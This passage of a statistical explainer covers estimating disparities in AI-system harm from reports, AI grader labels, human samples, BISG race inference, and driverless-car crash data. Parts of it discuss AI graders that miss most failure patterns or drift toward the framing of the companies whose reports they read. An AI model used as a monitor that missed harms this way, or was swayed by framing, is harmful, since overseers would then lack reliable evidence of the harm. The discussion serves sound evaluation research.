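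The human-labelled sample needs to be large. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. The model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the paper used those rates to correct the model's results for 65,704 pairs. Three false alarms in 94 are consistent with a false-alarm rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%. If the false-alarm rate were known only that precisely, A's flagged share of 3.76% could mean a harm rate anywhere from zero to 3.4%.

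*Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an AI grader that recognised only about a fifth of the patterns of failure in agents handling transactions. If a grader catches a fifth of the failures of each kind, no flags in 2,000 interactions would suggest a failure rate below about 0.75%. In that case, the paper goes too far in concluding that a near-zero flagged share reveals nothing about the true failure rate. But a grader that always catches one kind of failure and never catches four others would also recognise a fifth of the patterns, and a lack of flags would then reveal nothing about those four.

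High overall accuracy can hide a similar weakness. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6 read companies' descriptions of driverless-car crashes and identify which vehicle struck the other. The model was right 87% of the time. But among 26 crashes where the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car struck the other vehicle, the model agreed in only 7. Jang attributes this to the model drifting toward the framing of the companies, which write the descriptions. A chatbot's confident tone might influence a grader in the same way.

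Comparing AI grades with human ones cannot correct for information missing from the log. In 512 of the crashes, a separate field named a police agency, but the model judged 240 of them too minor to report to the police. In 237 of those, the description did not mention the police, so a human reader would have lacked that information too. Human graders can also miss the same harms as an AI model. If neither understands B's dialect, for example, their grades may agree closely even though both miss the harm.

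### Combining many AI grades with a few human ones

Newer methods use human grades for the estimate itself and AI grades to make it more precise. One of them, PPI++, a form of "prediction-powered inference", has people grade a random sample while the AI model grades everything. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives a formula that amounts to

harm rate = human-graded harm share + λ × (AI-flagged share of all interactions − AI-flagged share of the human-graded sample).

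Suppose people find harm in 90 of 2,000 interactions from B, or 4.5%. The AI grader from the table flags 4.32% of all B's interactions but 5% of those 2,000, which suggests that the sample contains too many suspicious cases by chance. The method corrects for this by subtracting the 0.68-point difference multiplied by a weight λ, which is set to make the estimate as precise as possible and is about 0.54 here. This gives 4.5% − 0.54 × 0.68% = 4.13%, closer to the true 4%.

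This grader misses 40% of B's harms, but it still makes 2,000 human grades about as informative as 2,900. A useless grader would get a weight near zero, leaving the human estimate almost unchanged. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a related estimator that uses the human grades to convert each AI score into an expected human grade. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, this estimator is equivalent to PPI++ in large samples when grades are yes or no.

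PPI++ needs new human grades for every group the analyst wants to compare. The sensitivity and specificity correction can reuse old grades, but only if the grader's error rates stay the same, and it becomes unstable if the grader is weak. Reusing A's error rates for B produced the misleading ratio of 1.32 above. PPI++ avoids that assumption, but its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the human grades.

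### Driverless cars and unreported human crashes

Crash comparisons between driverless cars and human drivers use several of these methods. Without them, Waymo's cars would look more dangerous than human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the full paper behind the IIHS study described earlier, includes 372 reported crashes of Waymo's driverless cars over about 50 million miles. That is 7.4 crashes per million miles, 83% more than the 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers in the same areas.

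The researchers read each description to exclude crashes that an ordinary driver would probably not have reported, and at least two of the three had to agree on each case. They kept 64 of the 372, which gives Waymo 1.28 crashes per million miles and the 68% advantage mentioned earlier. They were unsure about 39 of the 64, and counting only the other 25 would raise the advantage to 88%. The two rates would be equal only if people would normally report 203 of the 372 crashes. The judgements are subjective, but errors large enough to reverse the result seem very unlikely.

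Teoh and colleagues checked their judgements of which crashes were reportable against signs of police involvement, using 736 crashes from all companies. Police were involved in 68% of the crashes judged reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of the rest. The researchers infer that they probably kept too many crashes. However, they discarded so many that the 16% amounts to about 92 crashes, which brings the total with police involvement to about 180, more than the 159 they kept. Raising Waymo's rate in proportion would still leave it 64% below the human rate.

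Waymo instead raises the human figures by assuming that 32% of injury crashes are unreported, about twice the share in NHTSA's phone survey. Its latest data cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77. The table updates the earlier calculation with these figures and adds the survey's lower share.

| Human injury crashes assumed unreported | Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's rate compared with humans |
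|---|---|---|
| None | 2.56 | 74% lower |
| 15.4% (phone survey) | 3.03 | 78% lower |
| 32% (Waymo's benchmark) | 3.77 | 82% lower |

Even if people reported every injury crash, Waymo would have to be not reporting about three quarters of its own for the two rates to be equal. The adjustment for underreporting has more effect in cities where the gap is smaller. In Los Angeles, Waymo's injury crash rate is 65% below the benchmark with the adjustment and 49% below without it.

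Another approach is to compare only crashes that are hard to leave unreported. Waymo's rate of crashes in which an airbag deployed is 0.29 per million miles, against 1.61 for human drivers, which is again 82% lower without any correction for underreporting. Its rate for serious injuries and deaths, also uncorrected, is 95% lower. Waymo thinks these comparisons probably still miss more human crashes than Waymo crashes, in which case they understate its advantage.

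Airbag crashes are also easier to compare than injuries because driverless cars often travel empty. Jang found that 28% of more serious driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of human ones. Among driverless cars with someone inside, the figure was 44%. Fewer injuries are a real benefit, but empty cars account for about 42% of the gap.

For companies that do not publish their mileage, Jang uses the number of times other drivers hit their cars from behind as a substitute for exposure. In rear-end crashes between human drivers, there is one striking vehicle for every one struck. Driverless cars were the striking vehicle only 0.12 times for every time they were struck, or 0.14 times with the largest operator excluded (interval 0 to 0.45). This ratio would be misleading if driverless cars braked abruptly and were hit more often as a result. Teoh and colleagues found no sign of this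 for Waymo: among the crashes they kept, other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended cars with human drivers. The same check is not possible for companies that do not publish mileage.

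## What if group labels are guessed, reports are false or publicity changes reporting?

Audits and surveys can measure how readily each group reports, but the count of reports can still be wrong. Some reports may be false or carry the wrong group label, and publicity may change how readily people report. The table shows how each problem affects the running example. The last column divides the ratio of report rates by 0.3, the true ratio of reporting propensities, as an analyst who had measured the propensities earlier would do.

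| Problem | A's reports | B's reports | Ratio of report rates, B to A | Estimated harm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 60 | 0.6 | 2 |
| A fifth of each group's reports carry the other group's label | 172 | 88 | 1.02 | 3.4 |
| 0.1% of unharmed interactions also lead to a report | 298 | 108 | 0.72 | 2.4 |
| Publicity doubles A's propensity to report | 400 | 60 | 0.3 | 1 |

### Reports with the wrong group label

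Swapping a fifth of the labels moves 40 reports from A to B but only 12 from B to A, because A has more reports. B's report rate rises by almost half, and the two groups seem to report at nearly the same rate.

This assumes that the company knows each group's true exposure. If it guesses everyone's group with the same error rate, A appears to have 90,000 interactions and B 60,000, and the ratio of report rates becomes 0.77. Random errors in the report and exposure counts move the ratio towards 1 but not past it, as long as the guesses are better than chance. Guessing groups the same way for both counts is therefore safer than combining guessed labels on reports with accurate exposure.

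An analyst who knows the error rate can undo the swap:

B's true reports = (0.8 × 88 − 0.2 × 172) ÷ (0.8 − 0.2) = 60.

The result is sensitive to that error rate. The same calculation gives 70 reports if the analyst assumes 15% instead of 20%, and 46 if the analyst assumes 25%.

### Inferring race from names and addresses

Asking people for their group would avoid most of these errors, but the law sometimes forbids it and people may not want to answer. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) explains that US lenders generally may not collect applicants' race for loans other than mortgages. Health insurers don't know the race of most members, partly because people fear that disclosing it will lead to discrimination. On an incident form, a question about ethnicity could deter people whose reports are already scarce.

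Analysts therefore often infer race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). For each racial group, the method multiplies the share of people with a given surname who belong to the group by the share of the group's members who live in a given area. It then scales the results to add up to 100%. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) gives the example of someone called Diaz in zip code 90403, for whom the method estimates an 81% chance of being Hispanic and a 13% chance of being white. Many chatbot accounts have neither a surname nor an address, so the method suits banks and employers better than chatbot companies.

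BISG assumes that, within a racial group, surnames are unrelated to where people live. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) points out that relatives who share a surname often live near each other.

Many analysts then assign each person to the likeliest group. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, show that, with two groups in one area, this shrinks the gap between them:

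estimated gap = true gap × (1 − share of those labelled A who belong to B − share of those labelled B who belong to A).

When the company in the running example guesses everyone's group, a ninth of the people labelled A belong to B and a third of those labelled B belong to A. These errors shrink the measured gap in report rates from 0.08 to 0.044 percentage points, or 56% of its true size.

The formula assumes that names are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same area. In practice, errors in guessing race can also exaggerate a gap. In North Carolina car insurance data, Xin and colleagues found that these errors depended on a neighbourhood's racial mix and wealth, and were still related to premiums after controlling for other factors.

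Keeping each person's group probabilities instead of choosing one label reduces some errors. When Chasalow and colleagues assigned each Florida voter to the most likely group, they overstated the white share of voters by 5.8 percentage points. Averaging the probabilities understated that share by 1.4 points.

A method called BIRDiE uses surnames to estimate each group's outcome without labelling anyone. Suppose 80% of people with one surname and 20% of people with another belong to A, and the rest belong to B. If the two surnames have report rates of 0.184% and 0.136%, the report rate must be 0.2% for A and 0.12% for B. This again requires that surnames are unrelated to reporting among people of the same group and area.

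Marriage can violate that assumption. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) compared inferred race with the race stated by more than 38 million voters in six US states. A version of BISG that also uses first names was right for 64.8% of Asian men but 55.2% of Asian women, and for 85.8% of Hispanic men but 79.0% of Hispanic women. Much of the gap came from women who shared the surname of a partner of another race. These women also differed politically from other women of their race, and BIRDiE nearly doubled the apparent gender gap in party preference among Asian voters.

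Dasanaike derives the error when an analyst weights each woman by her probability of belonging to a group. Setting aside women of other races whom the method wrongly includes,

error = m(1 − m)(a − b) ÷ (mb + (1 − m)a) × difference in outcomes.

Here m is the share of the group's women who have a husband's surname from another race, b is these women's average probability of belonging to their own group, and a is the same average for the group's other women. About 13% of Asian women in the data had such a surname. If b were 20% and a were 70%, the error would be 9% of the difference in report rates between the two kinds of women. This error is small compared with a harm ratio of 2, but it could matter when comparing men and women within a group.

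### What can an analyst say without these assumptions?

Kallus and colleagues calculate the full range of disparities compatible with what the analyst knows. Suppose q is B's share of the people in a neighbourhood, and r is the share of all people there who report. The share of people who both belong to B and report must lie between

max(0, q + r − 1) and min(q, r).

If q is 90% and r is 0.2%, the range runs from 0 to 0.2%, because anywhere from none to all of the reports could have come from B. The lower limit rises above zero only if B makes up more than 99.8% of the neighbourhood, so for reports this rare, the bounds are useless unless the guess about group membership is almost certain.

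These ranges are more useful for common outcomes with good predictors of race. Kallus and colleagues used county and income to predict race in mortgage data. Their ranges contained the true racial gaps in approvals but could not rule out a gap of zero. In a study of doses of the blood thinner warfarin, genetic markers predicted race much better, and the ranges showed that an algorithm was less likely to recommend a high dose correctly for Asian patients than for others.

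### False reports and unequal review

In the running example, a false-report rate of 0.1% adds 98 reports to A and 48 to B. Both groups' report rates rise by about 0.1 percentage points, which moves their ratio towards 1. If only A's members filed false reports, the ratio would instead fall to 0.4.

False reports matter most when harm is rare. If both harm rates were a hundredth as large, A would send about 2 valid reports and 100 false ones, while B would send 0.6 valid reports on average and 50 false ones. The ratio of report rates would be 0.99 whichever group suffered more harm, because it would mostly reflect how readily people file false reports.

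To remove false reports, the company can review the 406 reports instead of checking all 150,000 interactions. Perfect reviewers would restore the counts of 200 for A and 60 for B. But suppose reviewers reject every false report and uphold 95% of A's valid reports but only 70% of B's, perhaps because B's members provide fewer documents. The counts become 190 and 42, and the estimated harm ratio falls to about 1.5, which is further from the true ratio of 2 than the estimate of 2.4 without review.

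Companies may also judge complaints inconsistently. The US financial regulator CFPB found that companies had used different definitions when marking complaints as "closed with non-monetary relief". The CFPB gives no breakdown by customer group, so the finding isn't evidence that companies treated groups unequally.

### Coordinated reporting

The CFPB received just over 150,000 complaints about credit reporting in 2019. In 2025 it received about 5.8 million, or 88% of all its complaints, according to Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026). The CFPB attributes the increase to credit repair firms, social media influencers, AI tools that file on people's behalf, and businesses that dispute accurate records. A critic quoted in National Mortgage News' *CFPB accused of siding with credit bureaus on complaints* argues that the numbers reflect real mistakes in people's credit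 reports.

Both explanations could be partly right. The three main credit agencies closed 2.1 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million the year before, and reported correcting or deleting more inaccurate entries. Many complaints therefore had some effect, although the inconsistent definitions make the exact number unreliable. Either way, credit reporting probably did not become almost forty times as harmful in six years.

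Coordinated reports can be true. Suppose a charity helps another 100 of B's harmed members to report, all using the same wording. B's reports rise to 160 and the ratio of report rates rises to 1.6, which correctly suggests that B suffers more harm. A filter that discarded near-identical reports would bring the ratio back to about 0.6. An analyst who kept them but still divided by the old propensity ratio of 0.3 would get a harm ratio of 5.3. Asking people how they came to report would let the analyst count these reports separately.

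A campaign can also cause false alarms in the sequential tests described earlier, which assume that reports arrive independently. In the betting example, each report from a group with 10% of the exposure multiplied the gambler's money by 1.9. Nine copies of the same letter in a row would turn 1 unit into 323, past the threshold of 290 for 29 groups.

Identity checks make mass filing harder but may also deter other people from reporting. The CFPB now requires anyone creating an online account to verify an email address and a mobile number. In National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt*, the head of a debt collection agency predicts that extra checks will deter genuine complaints without much reducing frivolous ones. An industry lawyer replies that real disputes are getting lost among the duplicates. If B's members are less likely to have their own phone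 number, the checks would lower B's reporting propensity more than A's.

### Publicity

In 2017 New Zealand moved 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine, which the country's medicines authorities said was pharmaceutically identical to the old drug. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* (MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie, 2020) tracked reports of side effects. Reports rose from 6 a month before any coverage to about 25 a month around the time of three newspaper and online articles, and to 79 a month during a series of television stories.

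MacKrill and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect side effects experience them or blame the drug for ordinary symptoms. If so, publicity changed people's experience as well as their willingness to report. The extra reports count as false if harm is defined as only the symptoms the drug itself causes, but not if it includes any symptom.

Women made up 79.1% of the people reporting and 64.5% of the drug's users, so they filed about twice as many reports per user as men, although MacKrill and colleagues call the two proportions similar. Publicity may have affected women more, or women may already have reported more side effects. To separate these explanations, we would need each sex's reporting rate before the coverage.

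When publicity reaches one group first, it can create a temporary disparity. In the opening table, it doubles A's reporting and cuts the ratio of B's report rate to A's from 0.6 to 0.3. If B's reporting doubles a few months later, the ratio returns to 0.6. An analyst could easily mistake these shifts for real changes in harm. A company's response can have a similar effect, for instance if its first refunds go to members of A, who then tell their friends that complaining works.

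Lawsuits may invite only one group to come forward. In the Workday case, the court authorised a notice to people who were 40 or older when they applied, with a deadline of 7 March 2026, according to KCCR's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*. The more than 15,000 people who joined the age claim can't be compared with younger applicants, who weren't invited.

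Publicity and harm often rise together. In January 2026, Australia's online safety regulator said reports of harmful AI content on X had doubled since late 2025, according to The Nightly's *Australia’s eSafety Commissioner ‘deeply concerned’ by sexual images created by Grok*. Users were prompting X's chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images, disproportionately of women and children. Use of Grok's image feature had surged, so harm probably increased. But the publicity may also have prompted people to report, so the doubling doesn't show how much harm increased.

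The research group AI Forensics studied Grok's output without relying on reports. According to Computer Weekly, the study covered 50,000 posts mentioning Grok over eight days and found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of images. Of those images, 81% showed people presenting as women. The study is better evidence of whom the images depicted than a count of complaints, but eight days of posts can't show how the problem had changed since the autumn.

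### Comparison with an unrelated harm

An analyst can try to measure a change in reporting by looking at another harm reported through the same channel. Suppose A's members also report billing errors, which have nothing to do with the AI system. If publicity doubles their reports of both AI harms and billing errors, and the company's accounts show no increase in billing errors, A's members have probably become twice as willing to report. Dividing the increase in AI harm reports by the increase in billing error reports correctly implies that the AI system's harm rate has not changed.

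Billing errors can also help compare the two groups. Suppose 1% of interactions in each group involve a billing error. With the running example's reporting propensities, A would report 100 of its 1,000 errors and B would report 15 of its 500. B's report rate for billing errors is then 0.3 times A's. Dividing the AI system's report-rate ratio of 0.6 by 0.3 gives the true harm ratio of 2.

This works only if the two groups' relative likelihood of reporting is the same for both harms. If everybody notices a billing error but B's members often miss the AI system's mistakes, the correction will be too small. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* recommends comparing outcomes that are detected in similar ways, such as major strokes and major fractures, which both require immediate hospital care. The correction also fails if publicity concerns only the AI system. Reports of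 billing errors would then stay level, and the analyst would mistake the extra AI reports for extra harm.

In the New Zealand data, the estimated increase in suicidal thoughts depends heavily on which symptom is used for comparison. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the television stories mentioned, rose 60-fold. Reports of dizziness, which the stories did not mention, rose 35-fold, and reports of withdrawal symptoms rose about 11-fold. Dividing by the rise in dizziness leaves a 1.7-fold increase in suicidal thoughts, while using withdrawal symptoms instead leaves a 5.6-fold increase. These figures are very uncertain because each baseline comes from only one or two reports. Dizziness and withdrawal symptoms are also poor comparisons because a change in the drug could affect them as well as suicidal thoughts.

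Wu, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal changes in auditory adverse event reporting*, used rashes and other skin reactions as a comparison for hearing problems in the VAERS vaccine reports. From 2018–September 2020 to 2021–2025, reports of hearing problems rose 22.8-fold and reports of skin reactions rose 5.3-fold, so the rise for hearing problems was about 4.3 times as large. After adjusting for the total number of reports, which also grew greatly, Wu and colleagues describe the number of skin reports as unchanged.

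The comparison is evidence that a general increase in reporting isn't the whole explanation. But it can't rule out the effect of publicity about hearing problems in particular, and skin reactions are an imperfect comparison because Covid-19 vaccines can cause them. Attention to hearing problems seems to have played a part. The share of all reports that involved hearing problems rose about sevenfold when the vaccines arrived, but it also roughly doubled among reports that involved no Covid-19 vaccine.
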